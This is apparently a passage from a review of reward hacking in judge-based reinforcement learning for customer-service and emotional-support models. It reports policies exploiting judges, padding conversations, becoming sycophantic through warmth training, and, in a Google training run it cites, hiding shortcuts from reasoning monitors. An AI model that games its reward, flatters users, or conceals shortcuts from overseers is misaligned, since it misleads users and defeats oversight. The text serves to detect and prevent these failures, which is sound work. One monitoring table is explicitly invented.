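A judge that agrees well with human raters before training can still reward the wrong replies later, because training changes what the policy writes. Suppose a judge gives full marks for empathy to any reply containing "I completely understand how you feel", and marks everything else correctly. If 2% of replies contain the phrase without deserving the marks, the judge is 98% accurate. But those replies score higher than the others in their GRPO groups, so each update makes the phrase more common. Once 60% of replies contain it without deserving the marks, the judge is 40% accurate.

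Random scoring errors average out over many replies, but systematic errors do not. The policy learns to write more of the replies that the judge scores too high and fewer of those it scores too low. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or over-optimisation.

### Marks the policy had not earned

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model learns to please its judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. One judge supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers, but its marks were not used in training.

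On answers from the untrained policy, the weaker of two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers then looked at the criteria that the policy had only just begun to satisfy, according to its judge:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all new credits

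| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judge wrongly credited about a tenth of the criteria on ordinary medical answers, but by the end it was therefore wrong about most of the policy's new marks. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score given by the training judge kept rising. The stronger judge, which had agreed with the panel on 92.1% of the medical criteria, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

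Across 53,447 criteria that two judges wrongly credited, three kinds of mistake were about equally common: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting something the answer never stated, and accepting content that was merely on the same topic. Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions. Rubric writers can prevent some mistakes of the first kind by splitting compound criteria. Meituan's persona principle, for example, gives a single mark for several requirements on how to reply to a hostile customer.

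Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version once, on single answers rather than conversations. The models on their panel may share some of the judges' mistakes, but the HealthBench result makes it less likely that the panel's preferences explain the difference.

### How quickly a policy finds a bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, so that they could tell exactly when a policy began to exploit them:

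reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 if the reply has the planted feature

The features were certain favoured words, stock blessings, self-praise and a particular layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on two kinds of task, with one feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the policy found the feature. The total reward then kept rising while the ordinary rubric score levelled off or fell.

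On health questions, the policy began to exploit blessings at about step 68, favoured words at step 91 and self-praise only at step 460. The order matches how often each feature had accompanied good answers early in training. Blessings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, while self-praise was clearly more common in poor ones. As good answers become more frequent, so do the features that often accompany them, which gives the policy more chances to learn that the judge rewards those features. Warm phrases often accompany good support, so if an empathy judge rewards them too generously, a policy would probably discover this early.

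The planted bias for self-praise damaged the health answers more than the one for blessings. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bias for blessings raised it only to 43.2, and training with the bias for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### Replies that grow alike

Once a policy finds a reply that scores well, it has little reason to try others. Wang and colleagues saw *PEER*'s replies become more repetitive late in training, and added a penalty for similarity:

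adjusted reward = reward ÷ [(1 + τ × similarity to the conversation) × (1 + τ × similarity to the other attempts)]

A small language model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity is the average cosine similarity between those lists. The factor τ protects short replies, since there are only so many ways to say goodbye. It depends on L, the average number of words in the group's outputs:

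τ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5 × (L − 5)))

τ is 0.18 for two-word replies and 0.92 for ten-word replies. When τ is close to 1, a stock reply that the judge gives 2.5 points, with a similarity of 0.4 to the conversation and 0.8 to the other attempts, gets an adjusted reward of 2.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.8) = 0.99. A more distinctive reply with 2.0 points and similarities of 0.3 and 0.5 gets 2.0 ÷ (1.3 × 1.5) = 1.03, so it gets the higher reward even though the judge scored it lower.

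Wang and colleagues tested the versions on ESC-Eval, where language models rate simulated support conversations, and on SAGE, which tracks the emotional state of a simulated person. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Version | Diversity | Safety | Empathy | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 77.4 | 98.8 | 91.2 | 72.5 |
| Untrained, prompt for three reasoning steps | 61.3 | 93.3 | 87.3 | 68.4 |
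| Fine-tuned on examples | 62.6 | 87.5 | 79.9 | 26.0 |
| Then trained with the judge | 67.9 | 96.3 | 91.0 | 73.5 |
| Trained with the judge and the penalty | 78.5 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 85.1 |

The penalty raised diversity from 67.9 to 78.5 but barely changed the overlap in wording between replies, which went from 0.156 to 0.151. It also accounts for most of the policy's advantage on SAGE, since training with the judge alone only returned the policy to the level of the untrained model with a plain prompt. The diversity scores don't show that reinforcement learning caused the repetition, because diversity was higher after training with the judge than before it, and the largest drop came from asking for reasoning steps.

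Safety fell from 96.3 to 91.6, which Wang and colleagues don't explain. The penalty may have discouraged safe replies to a crisis, which are bound to resemble each other because nearly all of them should direct the person to professional help. In a separate test with 104 messages disclosing a crisis, the untrained model directed the person to professional help in 9.6% of its replies, the fine-tuned model in 40.4% and the final policy in 30.8%. The last two differ by only ten replies, which could be chance. The test also left out the version trained without the penalty, so reinforcement learning itself, rather than the penalty, may have caused any decline. No version gave harmful material in any reply.

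The similarity penalty also counts against replies that restate the person's problem, since these resemble the conversation by design, and restatement is one of *PEER*'s eight support techniques. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies this sort of interaction and argues that the rule for combining several rewards can itself push a policy towards a secondary behaviour. A developer who adds a similarity penalty could exempt crisis replies from it and track safety separately.

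### Easy marks that add up

A policy can also collect marks by adding turns that are hard to get wrong. This becomes a problem when the reward for a reply includes the sum of all later marks. In conversation A, the policy refunded £24 before asking what was wrong. If the judge gives its four turns 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 1, subtracting a pass mark of 0.5 leaves −0.25, +0.25, +0.5 and +0.5. The refund's return is then +1.0, because three easy turns followed it. Two more polite goodbyes, each marked 1, would raise it to +2.0.

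Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose scoring by the worst step instead. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the lowest mark from that point on, and later steps receive zero:

- Sum of marks: +1.0, +1.25, +1.0, +0.5
- Worst step: −0.25, 0, 0, 0

The extra goodbyes no longer help, because they leave the lowest mark unchanged. In practice, the method, called PURE, multiplies each mark by a weight and then adds the results as usual:

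weight of a step = e^(−mark ÷ 0.1) ÷ sum of the same expression over all steps

In the example, the refund gets about 99% of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on mathematics with a reward model that scores each step of a solution. Steps that only planned a solution tended to score well and wrong calculations scored badly, so a policy trained on the sum of the step scores learned to plan without solving anything. Its training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 its average benchmark score was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. A policy trained on the lowest step score instead reached 49.3, but it still began to exploit the reward model at about training step 270. Reward models can also give high scores to replies with little or no content.

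Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems helped most, raising the average score to 53.3. These answers gave the policy some reward that did not depend on the reward model. A customer-service developer can do something similar with tasks where a program can check the result, such as the size of a refund.

None of the dialogue studies described here has tested worst-step scoring, which would unfairly penalize long conversations. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good turns, a conversation of five good turns has a 23% chance of at least one wrong failure, and a conversation of twenty has a 64% chance. The policy would therefore learn to keep conversations short. Worst-step scoring would also penalize a painful but necessary question for the distress it causes, a problem *MICA*'s returns avoid. Worst-step scoring seems better suited to short procedures, where one broken rule can spoil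 the whole result.

To detect padding, a developer can compare the average mark per turn with the number of turns. If conversations grow longer while the share of solved problems stays the same, the policy is probably collecting easy marks. *MICA*'s reward largely avoids this form of padding because a turn that leaves the person's needs unchanged earns nothing.

### Warmth that turns into flattery

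Training for warmth can make a model less accurate even without a judge to exploit. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used a language model to rewrite the chatbot replies in 1,617 real human-chatbot conversations, making them warmer but keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on questions with known answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

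| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

These increases are large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for plain questions. In one published example, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), which has the same title, gives a subtler example. Most models confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model might call it "an interesting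 response".

Several controls suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop for the smallest model on one test, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved. Instructing models to be warm, without any training, had a weaker and less consistent effect. The team's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reports that this instruction raised error rates by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another when the user stated a false belief.

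The study used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure what happens when a judge rewards empathy turn by turn. The warm and cold rewrites may also have differed in more than warmth. But the risk is plausible for any judge that treats agreement as understanding, and people who ask an emotional-support model for help are often sad. If the definition of cognitive empathy calls for clarifying or reframing, a reply can't earn those marks by agreeing with everything. That gives some protection, but only if the judge can identify false beliefs.

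A developer can test whether a model has learned to trade accuracy for warmth by asking it the same questions before and after training. Each question needs four versions: a plain one, one from a sad user, one from a user with a false belief, and one from a sad user with a false belief. In customer service, a user might believe that the company accepts returns for 60 days when the limit is 14. If errors rise mainly on the emotional versions, the rubric needs a separate accuracy score that warmth can't offset, like the override that *DOCTOR-R1* applies to unsafe replies.

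### Reasoning written for the judge

*PEER* gives half a point for each of three reasoning steps that the judge accepts. This is meant to improve the reply by improving the analysis behind it, but a policy can learn to write analyses that the judge accepts while leaving its replies unchanged. Even the best version of *PEER*'s judge missed most of the wrong emotion steps, so a wrong emotion step would usually still earn its half point.

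*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related problem that Google observed while preparing the model. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts (ways to pass a task's check without properly doing the task) accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

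In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

*PEER* rewards correct analysis instead of penalising an admission, so its reasoning won't necessarily become misleading in the same way. In both cases, though, once a judge scores the reasoning, developers can no longer assume that it shows why the model replied as it did. For example, the model may write "the person needs reassurance" because that analysis scores half a point.

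The simplest remedy is to score only the reply and not the reasoning, but this loses the extra training signal. A developer who wants to keep that signal can test whether the reasoning affects the reply. For example, they could change the strategy step from "offer comfort" to "suggest an action", let the policy continue from there, and see whether its reply changes. If it rarely does, the reasoning score is rewarding text that has little effect on the reply.

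### Rubrics that reward saying more

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still train a worse policy if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge with answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

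On a seven-point scale, the answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Language model judges often favour longer answers, so this bias can't explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones.

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% concerned errors or content that should not be there. It is easier to list what a good answer includes than every way it can go wrong. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to 42.5%, but fell slightly on the second kind, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics, so the evidence for this cause is only correlational.

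ByteDance's rubrics have a similar imbalance because they can weight desirable behaviour much more heavily than faults. Meituan's length limit protects better, but the policy can still fill two sentences with whatever the judge scores highly.

Researchers have proposed two general remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Random omission makes it harder for the policy to rely on one loophole, but it can't add a missing criterion. In dialogue, the replies being compared would also need to be scored on the same criteria, or a reply could win merely because the criterion it failed was left out.

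### A monitoring routine

The training judge's score doesn't reveal any of these problems, because it rises whether the policy improves or exploits the judge. A developer therefore needs measurements that don't feed into the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues use a schedule that is reasonable to copy, scoring a fixed set of 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. In these invented results, the policy starts to go wrong around step 100.

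| Step | Training judge | Held-out judge | Words per reply | Replies with the most common opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 31 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 33 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 41 | 24% |
| 150 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 54 | 51% |

The held-out judge should come from a different company than the training judge. Whether its score is rising matters more than how high it is. When it stops rising while the training judge's score keeps climbing, the developer should pause training and read the replies. Choosing the best checkpoint by the held-out score also favours replies that happen to score well with that judge, so the final test needs another judge or human raters.

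If a second judge is too expensive, the policy's own probabilities offer a partial substitute. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers per question, and measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally below zero and moves towards zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the gap measures how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

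Human readers should compare replies from early and late in training. A single late reply may look fine, and the problem becomes visible only when readers see that every reply has the same warm opening. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment, automated monitors that examined training steps in isolation missed three of the six cases of exploitation. An AI agent that compared early and late samples found all six, and its estimates of when they began were within 20 steps of the reference on average.

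A random sample of 30 replies has a 96% chance of including a fault that affects 10% of all replies, but only a 45% chance of including one that affects 2%. The developer should therefore also read the highest-scoring replies, where exploitation of the judge tends to be more common.

Developers need to measure length and repetition at every training step, which takes little compute, because training can collapse soon after the first signs of trouble. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, long, repetitive answers that the checking program accepted as correct first appeared at step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. The researchers then tried giving no reward to answers that their measure flagged as repetitive, but this didn't help much because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the measure didn't detect. Once a measure becomes part of the reward, the developer needs a different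 one for monitoring.

Rule checks should cover actions and promises as well as wording. For Meituan, a program could count promises to start a refund and vouchers issued before any question about the order. For emotional support, it could send the model a fixed set of crisis messages and count the replies that direct the person to help. With the similarity penalty, *PEER*'s overall average on ESC-Eval rose from 86.6 to 88.9 even though safety fell, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the fall.

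## Whether the gains hold with real people

Monitoring can catch a policy that exploits its judge, but the monitors are usually language models too. In most of these studies, one model plays the user, another scores the replies, and a third grades the trained policy. If all three treat long reassurance as comforting, the simulated user will calm down, the judge will give high scores, and the final test will show an improvement, even if a real person would have stopped reading after the first sentence.

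### A reward taken from a simulated person's feelings

The risk is greatest when the simulated user also supplies the reward. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way for emotional support. DeepSeek-V3 plays a person with a persona, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting to be heard or wanting advice. It also keeps an emotion score from 0 to 100, which it updates after every reply in five steps:

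1. Work out what the reply is trying to express.
2. Compare it with the person's goal and hidden intention.
3. Write down the person's thoughts.
4. Describe how the person feels about the reply.
5. Turn that feeling into a change of between −10 and +10.

The simulator then writes a message that fits the new mood. At a score of 100, the person says thank you and leaves, and at a very low score the person ends the conversation. In the experiments, the reward is the final score divided by 100. A score that starts at 50 and changes by +8, −3 and +10 ends at 65, for a reward of 0.65. This is an outcome reward, although the score accumulates turn by turn.

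Wang, Ma and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because the simulator follows fixed reasoning steps to produce each change. Readers can follow the reasoning, but they can't check it against what a person felt in the way they could check the answer to a sum.

The policy's score on a test of 100 new scenarios rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in that test as well. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the gain over the untrained model disappeared when the judges came from other companies.

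The hidden intentions also determine what the policy learns. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the person wants to hear that they were not at fault, and in another 57 they want praise for what they did. Agreement or praise therefore raises the reward in about a quarter of the scenarios, whether or not the person deserves it. In other scenarios, the person wants help reflecting on their own behaviour or a critical analysis of what went wrong, so a policy can't succeed by agreeing with everyone. Even so, praise became much more common during training, and the reward does not separately check whether that praise was honest.

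### A psychological scale that no person filled in

The case for trusting this emotion score comes from SAGE, the framework behind the simulator, which *PEER* also used as a test. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score correlates at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about the quality of relationships, such as those between clients and counsellors. The score also correlates at 0.79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally connected the conversations were.

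DeepSeek-V3 produced both sets of ratings. For the questionnaire, it read the thoughts that the simulator had written and judged how well they matched each statement. DeepSeek-V3 was also the default simulator, so the correlations mostly show that one model's judgments of how a person feels are consistent with each other. Four different simulators ranked the tested models similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.84, but simulators can make the same mistakes about what comforts people.

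In a separate check, four human annotators were given the same background information as the simulator and predicted whether the person's mood would rise or fall at 100 points in conversations. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with one another 78.5% of the time, so the simulator's reactions are plausible to an observer.

This check covers only the direction of each change, but the reward depends on its size. A person who gains 1 point after each of five replies ends 5 points higher, and one who gains 10 each time ends 50 higher. An annotator who predicted "rise" every time would agree fully with both. The annotators also predicted the feelings of a fictional character whose hidden intention they could read, which is easier than knowing how a stranger feels.

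### Customers who are too easy to serve

Studies of customer service have directly compared simulated users with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from tau-bench, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every run, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

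GPT-4o's behaviour as a customer suggests why:

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When something goes wrong, a person might write "This is ridiculous", while a simulator tends to offer its email address instead of its order number. To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues compare each simulated rate M with the human rate H:

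similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The formula compares overall rates, so a simulator could score 100 and still be polite at the wrong moments.

Among the 12 general-purpose models in the main comparison, Qwen3-235B, which played the help-seeker in *MICA*'s training, was the closest to people in communication style (60.8) but the furthest from them in reactions to errors (56.3). Different groups of people, compared with one another on those reactions, scored 93.5. These figures come from word matching in airline and retail conversations, so they may not carry over to emotional support. But a policy that rarely encounters annoyed users in training gets little practice at repairing bad replies.

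The simulators also rated the agent more generously than the participants did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and by 18% for overall quality. This would matter in training if simulators overrated fluent apologies more than blunt but useful answers, because the policy would then learn to apologise more.

Real customers also reveal their problem more slowly than simulated ones. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that people gave 56% of the relevant information in their first message, while simulators built by prompting a general assistant gave much more. If the simulated customer mentions the missing drink at once, the policy gets no practice in asking what was wrong, and a judge of procedure has no such question to reward.

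### Errors in both directions

Simulated users can make a task harder or easier for an agent than real people do. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from no successes in five simulated runs to five. The agent's average success rate was 50% in simulation and 45.2% with participants in the United States, but the gaps at some levels were much larger. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on those it had completed in 60% of simulated runs.

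Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A task that the agent completes one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of these tasks were easier than they looked. The gap at 60% is harder to explain this way. The same simulator's average over all retail tasks was about 68%, so repeating the simulated runs would more likely raise the 60% than lower it to 39%.

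The match also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. A developer who trains against one simulator that writes in only one way would not see this difference.

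Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation. The experiment itself may have caused some of the human errors, because participants were acting out written instructions and could misread them, while real customers are less likely to misunderstand their own complaints.

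### Customers who lose interest

Another limitation of role-players is that they have agreed to finish the task. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, avoided this by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. He gave a simulator each conversation up to some point, had it write the customer's next message, and had another language model classify the real and simulated messages.

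Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The real customers were weighing the offer in 21.9% of messages and the simulated ones in 40.1%. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy), the simulator overestimated the interest of eventual buyers by 0.09 and that of non-buyers by 0.40.

Even a perfect simulator would show some difference between the two groups. Two customers may write much the same messages although one has privately decided to leave. The simulator can't distinguish them, so its replies will tend to be too keen for the one who leaves and not keen enough for the one who buys. But Chen's simulator was too keen in both groups, which does count against it. A prompt saying it could act bored or impatient reduced the average error to about a fifth but barely changed the difference between buyers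 and non-buyers. Chen concludes that prompting can't fix the problem. The result also fits a simulator that had become nearly right on average but still couldn't distinguish the customers who were about to leave.

This was a sales setting, where customers can walk away, and someone with a ruined dinner has more reason to stay. But the customer's patience matters whenever a judge rewards asking questions. A policy trained on simulated customers who always answer cannot learn how many questions a real customer will tolerate.

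*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) describes existing emotional-support simulators as mostly cooperative, with too few simulated users who resist advice or disclose little. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) found frustration or hostility in 3.2% of people's remarks during visual tasks and 0.1% of simulated users' remarks. The human figure is about five remarks out of 154, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

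### Making the simulator harder

A developer might respond by making the simulator less cooperative. Wang, Ma and colleagues tried a more reserved version, whose mood improved after 33.1% of supportive replies instead of 52.4%. The policy trained with the ordinary simulator scored 79.2 with that simulator and 59.6 with the reserved one, so about 20 points depended on the simulated person's temperament. A policy trained with the reserved simulator did worse with both, scoring 66.4 and 44.7, probably because a policy early in training rarely earns rewards from a reserved person and so has few successes to learn from. Starting with easy users and adding difficult ones later might help, but this experiment didn't test that.

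Instructions alone may not make a simulator more realistic. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of its habits moved closer to human ones, but its overall similarity score over 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

A model can still learn something useful from an unrealistic simulator. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), strategies learned with simulated users transferred to human participants, even though the simulation misjudged when people would stop answering questions. A simulator used for training has to rank replies as people would, even if it doesn't reproduce human success rates exactly, and that ranking has to be tested with people.

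### A live test at ByteDance

Gao, Shen and colleagues tested OlaMind on real customers in two settings, community support and livestreaming. They randomly assigned half the users to OlaMind and half to the language model already in service. The test lasted a "complete business cycle", but they did not say how many days that was. The main measures were the share of sessions users marked as resolved and the share passed to a human agent.

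| Setting and version | Sessions | Change in resolved | Change in passed to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community support, before reinforcement learning | 5,000 | +11.79% | −2.55% |
| Community support, final version | 14,100 | +28.92% | −6.08% |
| Livestreaming, before reinforcement learning | 17,600 | +8.10% | −1.88% |
| Livestreaming, final version | 8,800 | +18.42% | −7.12% |

All four comparisons were statistically significant. The results don't include the underlying rates, so it isn't clear whether the changes are percentage points or percentages of the old rate. Conversations with the final version were over 20% shorter. Resolution improved for all 14 kinds of community support request, but transfers to human agents rose slightly for two of them.

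This is good evidence that the whole system helped real customers, but much weaker evidence about the judge's contribution. About two-fifths of the improvement in resolution appeared after the model was fine-tuned on examples, before any reinforcement learning. The rest appeared after two rounds of reinforcement learning with another round of fine-tuning between them. The second reinforcement learning round kept the rewards for general quality and the written rubrics, and added rewards for length, forbidden wording, business risk and invented facts. Gao, Shen and colleagues removed these rewards one at a time only in offline tests. They also compared each version with the old model rather than with the other versions, so the difference between versions could partly reflect different customers or dates.

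Both measures can improve even if the service doesn't. A customer may mark a problem as resolved because the agent promised something that never happens, and transfers fall if the agent makes it harder to reach a person. Daily checks of live conversations found critical business risks in fewer than 0.05% of cases, which is somewhat reassuring. They also found a rate of invented or unsupported content "under 10%", which could still mean many wrong answers.

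Gao, Shen and colleagues also had people compare 1,000 samples without knowing which version had written them. Rated on a scale of good, same or bad, the final version did 35.6% better than the one before reinforcement learning. Like the live test, this comparison supports the later training as a whole but can't isolate the effect of any one reward.

The human comparison of CARE with RLVER comes closer to isolating the effect of the criteria, since both policies started from the same model. But the annotators were outsiders reading single replies, so we can't tell from their preference for CARE whether a distressed person would have felt better after the whole conversation.

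### Whether the empathy lasts

Testing whole conversations matters because a model's empathy may fade as they go on. Shayegani and colleagues found that the effect of instructing a model to be empathetic shrank sharply as conversations grew longer, while models with small add-on modules trained for empathy sustained it better. They measured this improvement with their own metrics and reward models and did not test the trained models with users. They also trained on pairs of more and less empathetic conversations, so their result isn't evidence for turn-by-turn judging in reinforcement learning.

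Their data do show that the question matters to users, since perceived empathy correlated at 0.64 with satisfaction in conversations with real participants. The participants also rated the chatbot's empathy at each turn. The same procedure with a trained policy would show whether people still find it empathetic after the eighth or tenth reply, or tire of hearing the same kind of sympathy.

### The test that would isolate the judge

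None of the studies described here has assigned live customers at random to policies that differ only in whether training used a turn-level judge. For food-delivery complaints, the test could have three groups:

- Outcome only: training uses the simulated customer's satisfaction and the voucher penalty.
- Judge, one total: training also uses the judge's marks, added up into a single score for the conversation.
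- Judge, turn by turn: training uses the same marks, but each turn gets its own.

The difference between the outcome-only group and the turn-by-turn group would measure the judge's whole contribution. Comparing both with the group given one total score would separate the effect of the judge's criteria from the effect of crediting the right turns. All three groups would need the same starting model, simulator, outcome reward and number of training conversations.

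The developer should train each version several times and divide its customers among the resulting policies. Otherwise, one lucky training run could determine the result, no matter how many customers took part. Assigning policies by customer rather than by conversation ensures that someone who returns with the same problem gets the same policy.

The number of customers depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, a common approximation is

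customers per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the resolution rate and d the difference. If 60% of complaints end in a resolution, detecting a five-point improvement takes about 1,500 customers per group, and detecting a two-point improvement takes 9,600. Variation between training runs adds to these numbers. ByteDance's test had enough sessions for this kind of comparison, so a large company could afford it.

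The company should measure success independently of the judge's marks, by asking customers how satisfied they are, counting how many contact it again about the same problem within a week, and having auditors check whether the compensation was correct. It needs both the customers' views and the auditors' checks. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench's program had marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it had passed. Some disagreements occurred because the program was too strict, and others may have occurred because participants couldn't see the agent's mistake.

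A test of emotional support would need different measures and more protection. Participants should know they are talking to an AI, and trained staff should be ready to take over in a crisis. Researchers could ask participants how understood they felt right after the conversation, and ask a few days later whether it had helped. The follow-up matters because a policy trained to improve someone's mood by the last turn is not rewarded for how they feel afterwards.
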